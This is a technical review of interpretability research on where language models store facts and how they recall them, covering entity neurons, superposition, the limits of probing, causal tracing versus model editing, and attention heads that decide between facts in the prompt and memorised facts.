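In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how early feed-forward layers look up the sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B and about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. For two-token names, they reduced the lookup to five feed-forward layers (2 to 6) whose input is the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname. This reduced model predicted the right sport 86 percent of the time.

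The lookup can't simply add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that says nothing about someone called Michael Duncan. Some part of the model has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and in principle one neuron can do this:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1)$$

Each term is 1 if the name is present and 0 if not, so the neuron is active only when both names are present. The researchers tested whether the layers contain many such neurons, each detecting names directly from their tokens and outputting all the facts the model stores about the person.

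If single neurons held the facts about a person, the five layers should work independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance considerably. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about that person. However, removing neurons one at a time had almost unrelated effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year he was drafted and the year of an Olympics, both of which are numbers.

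They also measured how much of the "both names" response arises within a neuron. For a neuron's activity $E$, they computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan})-E(\text{Keith Jordan})-E(\text{Michael Smith})+E(\text{Keith Smith})$$

A neuron that only adds up evidence might have activities of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives 0. One that responds only to the full name has 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 1. For the neurons that most directly affected the answer, typically about 23 percent of this quantity arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining.

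One neuron, in layer 5, did have an interpretable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89 percent of the time, and the model predicted "baseball" less confidently without it. But it contributed to hundreds of facts rather than holding a single one, and it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

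Superposition would explain why such neurons are hard to read. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each fact sets a different pair of them to 1. There are six pairs, so the layer can hold six facts, and each neuron takes part in three of them. A later component can detect the fact for neurons 1 and 2 by adding their activations and checking that the sum exceeds 1.5. The sum is 2 when that fact is active, and 1 or 0 when any other single fact is. But if the facts for pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are active together, all four neurons are on and all six facts appear to be present. The scheme therefore works only if few facts are active at once. This is normally the case, since a sentence about Michael Jordan, for example, involves very few of the facts a model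 has stored.

If each fact is stored as a pattern of five neurons out of 100, there are more than 75 million possible patterns, although those that share four neurons are hard to tell apart. Removing one neuron would then weaken many facts by a fifth each but erase none. That would fit the small effects Niu and colleagues found.

Giving each fact its own neuron would also waste capacity, as Garcia and colleagues point out. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so one neuron per fact would limit it to that many facts. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in smaller models, its weights could hold 16 billion bits, or 800 million facts of 20 bits each, which is more than a thousand times as many. The real number is surely far lower than 800 million, because few facts appear often enough in the training data.

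Even with superposition, some computations need only a small group of neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons seemed a poor unit of analysis partly because earlier comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward block's output instead of its neurons' activations. With the activations, they could reproduce a behaviour using about a hundredth as many units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had connected to addition. The model also uses some of them for questions about hours and weekdays. A gradient-based score that takes little compute recovered 17 of the 28. In both papers the useful unit is a small group of neurons, and the addition neurons carry out a procedure rather than hold a fact.

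### Entity cells

The best recent evidence for single neurons concerns the people and places that facts are about. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, whatever the prompt asks about it. The title refers to an old neuroscience hypothesis that a single brain cell might represent one's grandmother.

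They chose 200 popular entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded each neuron's activation $a$ and compared it with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 general prompts:

$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The mean and standard deviation of $z$ are taken over the prompts about one entity. The stability score $S$ is high for a neuron that is unusually active, and to a similar degree, on all of these prompts. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

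A neuron can also score high by chance because the score uses only two prompts per entity, which the researchers list as a limitation. A neuron with $z$ values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, while one that responds far more strongly, with values of 20 and 24, scores 242. The case for entity cells therefore depends on the interventions that followed.

Yona and colleagues ran the search on seven models and got the clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B. In 99 percent of cases, the top cell was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. To test a cell, they multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. For the Obama cell, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the model lost facts about the cell's entity without breaking down in general.

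A factor of −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds, rather than just removing its contribution. This could push the hidden state away from "Obama" even if the model could do without the neuron. The test therefore shows that the neuron has a selective influence, but not that the model needs it.

The second test asked whether the cell alone is enough. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At X, they set the neurons in the cell's layer to their average values across entities and then set the Obama cell to a value typical of Obama. They counted a trial as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions.

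The test covered the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. With the matching cell, the model answered 69 of them (63.3 percent). With the average values alone, or with another entity's cell, it answered two (1.8 percent). Using the five highest-ranked cells instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 63.3 percent is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the difference between the typical value and the average, and reported the best. At the higher strengths, the neuron's value vector may dominate the hidden state at X, which doesn't happen in normal use. So the result shows that the vector the neuron writes is enough to point the model to Obama, but it is weaker evidence of what the neuron does at its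 usual strength.

Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several scripts mostly shared one too. For 190 of the 200 entities, the top neuron was the same in the model and its instruction-tuned version. Models from other families gave weaker results.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, entities that also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
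| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Outside the Qwen family, the top cells were also spread over more layers and tended to be deeper. In OLMo, injection had a high success rate, but suppressing a cell also damaged recall of the control entity. Even the newer Qwen3-8B, whose cells are again in early layers, responded less clearly to the interventions. The evidence for entity cells is thus strong for popular entities in one model and its instruction-tuned version. It isn't known why that model has so many.

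### Identity or facts

A neuron that can restore the name of Obama's wife might store that fact in its value vector. Or the vector might only identify Obama, and later feed-forward layers add his attributes, as in the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described. Injection can't distinguish between these possibilities because all the later layers still run afterward.

Yona and colleagues favour the second reading, and the neurons' position in the network supports them. If a neuron in layer 2 wrote out a person's attributes, the later layers would have little left to do at that name. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tests which layers are needed. The researchers asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue but let only a few chosen layers process her name, filling in the others with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They looked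 for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German". For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, one layer was not enough. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so a single neuron is even less likely to complete the lookup. The Google DeepMind result also supports this, since different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan.

Some neurons are also too general to hold one entity's facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may partly track that word, although Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons. The model needs something besides the shared Madrid neuron to distinguish facts about the club, such as its stadium, from facts about the city, such as its mayor.

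The first reading could still be right because of superposition. A value vector in this model has 3,584 entries and could hold several attributes at once, so an entity cell might store several facts about Obama. But the cell's activation would be a single number that strengthens or weakens all of them together. To change his wife's name and keep his birthplace, someone would have to rewrite the vector. When Yona and colleagues tried to change his wife's name, they searched for a new vector to add at Obama's name instead of adjusting the cell's activation.

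On this evidence, entity cells more likely give access to facts than store them. The severing test that Meng and colleagues used could test this more directly. An experimenter would activate the Obama cell at X while fixing the outputs of the later feed-forward layers at X to their values without that activation. If the model still named Obama's wife, the neuron's own vector would have to contain the fact. Yona and colleagues don't report such a test.

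## What probing, tracing and editing can show about where a fact is stored

The arguments so far conclude that a fact is "in" a layer because a probe can read the answer there, because restoring the layer's output brings the answer back, or because rewriting the layer's weights changes the answer. Saying that a fact is "in" some part of the model can mean four things: the answer can be read there, the model uses that part when it answers, an edit there changes the answer, or the weights there store the fact by linking the subject to the answer.

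An example with three feed-forward blocks shows how these properties can occur separately. Suppose block 1 detects the name of a country and sets the second channel to 1 for France and −1 for Italy. Block 2 is the three-neuron lookup table from the earlier example, which raises the score of "Paris" to 3.5 and that of "Rome" to 0.5 when the country is France. Block 3 handles punctuation.

A probe trained on the vector between blocks 1 and 2 can predict the capital every time before the model has looked it up, because the probe only has to learn that a positive second channel goes with "Paris". Knocking out block 1 leaves "Paris" and "Rome" tied, so the model needs this block even though it contains no capitals. If we edit block 3 to add 5 to the score of "Rome" for France, the model answers "Rome" with a probability of about 88 percent, although block 2 still holds the old fact.

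| Property of a site | Method that tests it | Where it holds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is readable | Probing | After blocks 1, 2 and 3 |
| The model uses the site | Restoration, knockout | Blocks 1 and 2 |
| An edit changes the answer | Model editing | Blocks 1, 2 and 3 |
| The weights store the fact | None of these alone | Block 2 |

### Training a probe and checking what it has learned

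Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer to predict the correct option in four multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran the model once per question and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, as the input to that layer's probe. They trained each probe on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that every question was tested once. For comparison, they calculated the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent correct option.

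High accuracy doesn't prove that the model has worked out the answer, because the probe is a trained classifier and may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They were probing ELMo, an early language model built on a recurrent network, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo contains no information about these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

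$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained almost nothing on the real tags, but it could memorize nearly all the random ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but clearly lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). So the layer with the highest probe accuracy isn't necessarily the one that represents a property best. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

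Control tasks are less informative for facts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probed models for geographical knowledge and, as a control, randomly shuffled the correct answers ten times. If each subject appears only once, a probe can't memorize the subjects in its test set, so its accuracy on shuffled answers is mostly what guessing would achieve. A probe can still learn regularities in names, such as that an institution with "Madrid" in its name is probably in Spain. Shuffling removes these regularities along with the facts, so high selectivity can't show whether the probe read a fact the model recalled or made a good guess from the name.

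### The depth at which facts become readable

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that probe accuracy on SciQ and BioMixQA, the two benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, rose through the middle and late layers of all three models they tested. On LogiQA and MathQA, which require inference or calculation, accuracy stayed near the baseline in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B but rose from about layer 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B. At its best layer, the Qwen probe beat the baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, so the contrast between knowledge and reasoning in that model depends largely on SciQ.

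The two kinds of benchmark had different prompt templates, so the researchers also ran every benchmark with both templates. The probes still did better on the knowledge questions. The researchers draw no causal conclusions because they didn't intervene in the models. They probed the last token, where the model prepares its answer, and the prompt already contains the options. The depth at which accuracy rises may therefore be where the model selects an option, which could be many layers after it recalled the relevant fact at an earlier token.

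*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) instead measures how well a linear readout finds the answer in the subject's hidden state, using only facts the model knows. The answer was already partly readable at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, as one would expect if names give away part of the answer. Readability then rose through the middle layers and peaked about three quarters of the way through the model, where the readout scored three to four times as high as always giving the most common answer.

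In a model with 32 layers, a linear readout that peaks three quarters of the way through peaks at layer 24. When Kwon and colleagues restored hidden states at the last subject token of Llama 3.1 8B, the effect peaked at layer 4. A single process could produce both results. Restoring a hidden state can help even if the state only identifies the subject, but a linear readout works only if the state encodes the answer. After attention heads have carried the answer to the end of the prompt, it can still be read at the subject token, but restoring it there no longer helps. Neither peak has to be at the layer whose weights supplied the answer.

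Probes can also find information that doesn't determine the model's answer. *DePass* (2025) trained a probe for each layer of several Llama and Qwen models to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were often more than 90 percent accurate in the middle to late layers. But *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies cases in which the right word can be decoded from the hidden state, yet the model still picks a wrong one at the final step.

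An answer that can be read from a hidden state may not come from the fact in question. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, multiplied GPT-2 XL's intermediate hidden states by the output embedding matrix, which requires no trained probe. For "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" ranked among the top ten words by layer 3. They suspect the model was simply matching "downtown" with "Seattle", because "Seattle" no longer appeared that early when they reworded the prompt to put "downtown" near the beginning.

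### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Restoration and knockout avoid these problems by changing what the model computes. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. Averages over many facts had supported this assumption, but Peter Hase and colleagues tested it on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

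For each fact, they traced the feed-forward outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at any token. They also used ROME to insert a false answer, making separate edits at nine of the model's 28 layers. Writing $p$ for the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

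Tracing did not show where to edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's traced effect and how well an edit worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had strong traced effects outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The choice of edit layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the traced effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

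These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for the traced effect to explain. Most of the 94.7 percent must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. But the ceiling can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues got the same outcome with other editing methods, with success measured on rewordings and neighbouring facts, and on GPT-2 XL. The high scores also show that ROME can change a fact almost anywhere in the model.

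They next tried editing tasks that should be more like tracing, such as erasing the true answer or making it more probable. The closest match, which they call Fact Forcing, adds noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. The traced effect did help predict success on this task, but it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, because each layer depends on receiving the right input from those before it. They still think tracing shows where the model's vectors carry factual information. Editing tests where an intervention works best, which they consider a different question.

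### Edits that work in layers without the fact

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact. Because a feed-forward block usually has several times as many neurons as output channels, many patterns of neuron activity cancel out and add nothing to the hidden state. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each block has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Activity in these dimensions can still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and an edit can connect this unused difference to the answer.

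A block with two neurons shows the principle. Its output channels raise the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". Neuron 1 is active for the Eiffel Tower, but its value vector is zero. Neuron 2 writes to the "Rome" channel and is inactive for the tower. The block therefore adds nothing when the tower's name comes up. ROME's formula, with $C$ as the identity matrix, now gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

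After the edit, neuron 1 writes "Rome" whenever the tower is mentioned, whatever the wording, and answers about subjects that don't activate neuron 1 stay the same. The edit needed only a neuron that distinguishes the tower from other subjects, not a stored fact about the tower's location. This weakens the earlier argument that if an edit carries over to rewordings, it must have reached the place where the fact was stored.

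Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for a single direction in a block's neuron activity that could switch an answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They copied the activity along this direction from a run about the Colosseum into a run about the Eiffel Tower, which often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that normally cancels out. Copying the block's entire activity had almost no effect, although it should have worked at least as well if the block normally carried the difference between the two cities.

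Makelov and colleagues then approximated ROME edits with interventions of this kind. The two matched closely in layers 20 to 35, and without the part that cancels out, the approximation's rewrite score fell below 0.001. In a separate task about names in a sentence, they still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which rules out any information stored there. For facts, they judged success only by the edited prompt and a measure of the overall change to the model. They show that a successful edit can't establish where the original fact was stored, though not that every ROME edit works this way.

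One example from Benz and colleagues suggests that an edit may not replace the old fact where it was stored. Unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and words related to that country first reach the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its original place, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. A single example can't establish a general pattern.

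The same problem arises with attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of its 1,024 heads and had made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. The same method worked much worse on 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right place. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were as effective, none of which had high probe accuracy.

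This comparison shows why an edit needs equally good edits at other sites as controls. The lesson may not transfer fully to facts, because truthfulness is a general tendency that could plausibly be switched on from many places in a model. The edits were also not entirely local, since they wrote only through the chosen heads but their strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer.

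### Traces that move with the wording

Benz and colleagues also asked whether tracing identifies the same layer when the wording changes. In GPT-2 XL, they traced "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. They traced two wordings of the Space Needle's location to layers 18 and 14. These are a few handpicked prompts, and the researchers say the variability needs a proper study.

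The Eiffel Tower prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" begin with the same words. GPT-2 XL computes each hidden state from only the current and earlier tokens, so its hidden states at "Tower" are identical in both prompts. If the model recalls anything about the tower at that token, it does so at the same layers in both. Yet the traces differ by four layers. This difference must come from the model's processing of later tokens or from the random noise in the corrupted runs, not from a difference in where the weights store the fact.

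Park and Jo compared tracing with editing in two masked diffusion models. They used MEMIT to edit four neighbouring layers at a time, shifting the group by one layer for each test, and recorded how often the model produced the new answer. They calculated the rank correlation between these success rates and the traced effects. A correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the layers in the same order. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in later layers after the traced effect had declined.

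The methods for finding a fact agreed much better with one another. In both models, the traced effects had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the effects of knocking out feed-forward layers and with an estimate based on gradients, so the low figure for Dream doesn't suggest that tracing failed there. High correlations are easier to reach here than in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, because neighbouring windows share most of their layers and the curves are averages over many facts. The 0.98 for LLaDA shows that tracing found the right general region in that model, but it doesn't show whether tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

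In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, the traced effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91 percent of the time at the last token and 62 percent at the first.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced general rules instead of facts. They used 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. For the geometric mean, these could be $\sqrt{ab}$, "the square root of the product of the numbers", and the result 12 for the numbers 16 and 9.

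| Model | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

They read this as evidence that models store different forms of a rule at different depths. But an instance requires the model to calculate, so the later peak could also show where it does the arithmetic with a rule it has already recalled. Tracing can't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring either the rule or the result of the calculation would bring back the right answer.

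Their editing results suggest that tracing can help in choosing which layers to edit. They applied one edit for formulas and descriptions to the early layers and another for instances to the middle layers. This scored an average of 14 percentage points higher than the best existing method on applying the edited rule to numbers, and 50 points higher on consistency across the three forms. However, the existing methods edited each form separately, while the new one changed all three in the same model. The gain may therefore owe as much to editing the forms together as to the choice of layers.

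### Whether a band of layers is precise enough

Defenders of tracing can reply that it locates recall only to within a band of layers. Meng and colleagues restored ten feed-forward outputs at a time, and MEMIT edits several layers. With windows of ten layers, traces centred on layers 12, 16 and 20 would all include layers 15 and 16. Benz and colleagues also report that their traces tended to converge on the same region, though not on the same layer.

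This is a good answer to the results on paraphrases and is compatible with the agreement between tracing, knockout and gradients in the diffusion models. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early to middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The claim that models use these layers to recall facts is therefore fairly well supported, at least on average over many facts.

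Even with this reply, successful edits aren't evidence of where a fact is stored. In GPT-J, ROME worked at layers 17, 21 and 25 as well as in the band of layers that MEMIT edits, so its success in that band doesn't indicate that the original fact was stored there. Likewise, the poorer results from editing attention weights are only weak evidence that attention doesn't store facts.

A band is also too coarse to separate recognizing a subject from recalling facts about it. The severing test can't separate them either, because it freezes all the feed-forward processing at the subject at once.

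Researchers could test how reliable probing, tracing and editing are on models in which they know where the facts are stored, such as Garcia and colleagues' transformers with constructed feed-forward blocks. They could measure how often each method picks out the right block and how often it also picks out blocks that contain none of the facts.

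## How models use facts supplied in the context

A fact in the prompt is easier to follow through the model than one in the weights, because we know which token states it. For example, to complete "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is" with "London", the model has to move information from the position of the first "London" to the last token, and only attention can do this.

A single head is enough if its query at the last "is" matches the key at "London", so that its output is mainly the value vector from "London". The prompt has 12 tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one. If "London" gets a scaled attention score 5 higher than each of the other 11 tokens, it receives $e^5/(e^5+11)$, or 93 percent, of the attention. Suppose that, with full attention on "London", the head's value and output matrices would raise the score of the word "London" by 6. At 93 percent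 attention, the head raises it by about 5.6.

The model also stores the real capital in its weights. Suppose "London" and "Paris" are the only two words in the vocabulary. If other heads extract the real capital and add 4 to the score of "Paris", "London" gets a probability of 83 percent. If they add 8 instead, "Paris" gets 92 percent.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The query at "is" has to match the key at "London", although the two words are unrelated. Induction heads make this match by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This takes two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that previous token to the hidden state, so the vector at "London" also contains "comes after 'is'". The second, the induction head itself, has a query at the final "is" that matches keys containing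 this record, and it copies "London" from there.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, score heads by giving the model a sequence of $N=1{,}000$ tokens twice. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

With $N=4$, the sequence is A B C D A B C D. The second B is at position 6, so the formula uses its attention to position 3, which is C. A head that always gives all its attention to the token after the earlier copy scores 1.

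They then tested whether models need these heads to repeat a list in order. Each prompt had ten lists of 14 letters, with copies of the earlier lists as examples, and the model had to copy the last one. The table gives the probability that the model followed a letter it had produced with the next letter in the list. The random heads came from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
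|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models, although the gap was small in the base Llama model. When 100 heads were removed, random heads often did about as much damage, probably because the models were breaking down in general. Copying a list of letters is also the task that suits induction heads best. The experiment doesn't show that a model depends on them to answer a question about a passage, since the question rarely repeats the passage word for word.

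Researchers who study long prompts use the broader term "retrieval head" for a head that attends to the relevant passage, wherever it is in the prompt, and copies from it as the model writes its answer. In these heads, the match between query and key can depend on meaning as well as on repeated words. Some papers also use the term for heads with a different function, extracting facts recalled from the weights.

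### The position that holds the answer

When a model recalls a fact from its weights, much of the processing happens at the last token of the subject, where feed-forward layers add attributes that attention heads later extract. Models retrieve facts from the prompt differently. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) used prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", followed by the start of an answer, "Your dog's name is". A second version named the dog Rocky. Jumle copied hidden states at one position from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured how much of the difference between the two names' scores this restored.

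Copying the state at the name produced full recovery. Copying the state at "dog" in the question, which comes after the name and could have received information from it through attention, produced no recovery at any layer. Full recovery in the first layers proves little, because the name is the only token that differs between the prompts, and restoring its embedding makes the two runs identical. But recovery stayed complete until late in both models, so the information that determined the answer was still at the name's position after most of the layers had run.

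Blocking attention largely supports the same conclusion. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, preventing the answer position from attending to the name in the last five layers removed 59 percent of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Jumle attributes the remaining benefit to other tokens that pass the name on. Blocking attention to "dog" had no effect. These results come from only seven facts and two small models, but they are consistent with copying, which does not require the subject to hold the answer.

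Jumle's main experiment shows why it matters that attention can go back to the original position. For each fact, Jumle averaged the change it caused in the hidden states of late layers, then added this fixed vector in a later conversation without the fact. The two Qwen 3.5 models used the fact properly in at most 15 percent of replies, compared with 96 to 98 percent when it was in the prompt. At higher vector strengths, they tended to repeat the name, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". A fixed vector promotes the name at every token, whereas attention heads can retrieve it from the prompt when a reply needs it and ignore it otherwise.

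### Context heads and memory heads

When a prompt contradicts a fact stored in a model's weights, researchers can see which attention heads favour which source. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) stated a false capital and then asked for the real one: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They calculated how much each head added to the scores of "London" and "Warsaw". They called heads that favour the prompt's answer in-context heads and heads that favour the memorized answer memory heads.

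Changing one of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B redirected most answers. Multiplying the value vectors of a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the prompt from 26 to 86 percent and cut memorized answers from 43 to 4 percent. The negative factor reverses the head's effect, so in the toy example its 4 points for "Paris" would become −2.8 and lower the memorized answer's score. Strengthening the memory head had much less effect, raising memorized answers only to about 50 percent. The intervention failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, so it seems to be a head for places more than a general switch between memory and context.

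Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, argued that models have more general "memory heads" and "context heads". (This is a different group from the Jin and colleagues who studied massive values.) In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the last token to different parts of a prompt that misstated a country's capital. When the model gave the memorized capital, blocking the false capital made the memorized answer more probable, and blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. So the model used the same statement for both answers, copying the false capital from it and recalling the memorized one from the country's name.

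They then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models, removing the heads that favored the prompt raised the average share of memorized answers about capitals from 50 to 94 percent, and removing the heads that favored memory raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50 to 89 percent. Removing the heads found on capitals also worked for other relations, but less well in some cases. In GPT-2 XL, memorized answers rose from 59 to 98 percent for capitals but only from 37 to 51 percent for countries. They did not test whether removing the heads harmed the models in other ways.

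An attention head that favours a remembered fact over one in the prompt may be suppressing copying rather than recalling the fact. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model gave the false answer 96 percent of the time. The heads that favoured "Google" attended to "Google" in the prompt. The two heads that most favoured "Apple" also attended to "Google", but they lowered its score. Lowering the score of "Google" by 2 changes the difference between the two scores as much as raising the score of "Apple" by 2, so ranking heads by that difference can't separate recall from suppression of copying.

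When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer by five in these two heads, correct answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. The same change in three heads of Pythia 6.9B raised them from 30 to 50 percent. These results suggest that heads do not always copy the tokens they attend to.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work after finding that GPT-2 had not learned the true answer to almost half of the original prompts. When they removed these prompts, the main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly supported the false answer, but support for the true one was spread over many heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the false answer's score fell markedly, which suggests that much of the earlier effect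 came from completing a repeated sentence.

### Heads that switch roles

All these labels assume that a head keeps its role when the prompt changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma 2B with questions about capitals. One set of prompts stated a false capital in a single sentence, and the other supported the same false capital with a coherent passage of invented evidence. The researchers picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the first set, then removed the same heads in the second.

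| Head removed (layer, head) | Prompt's answer, one false sentence | Prompt's answer, coherent passage | Memorized answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

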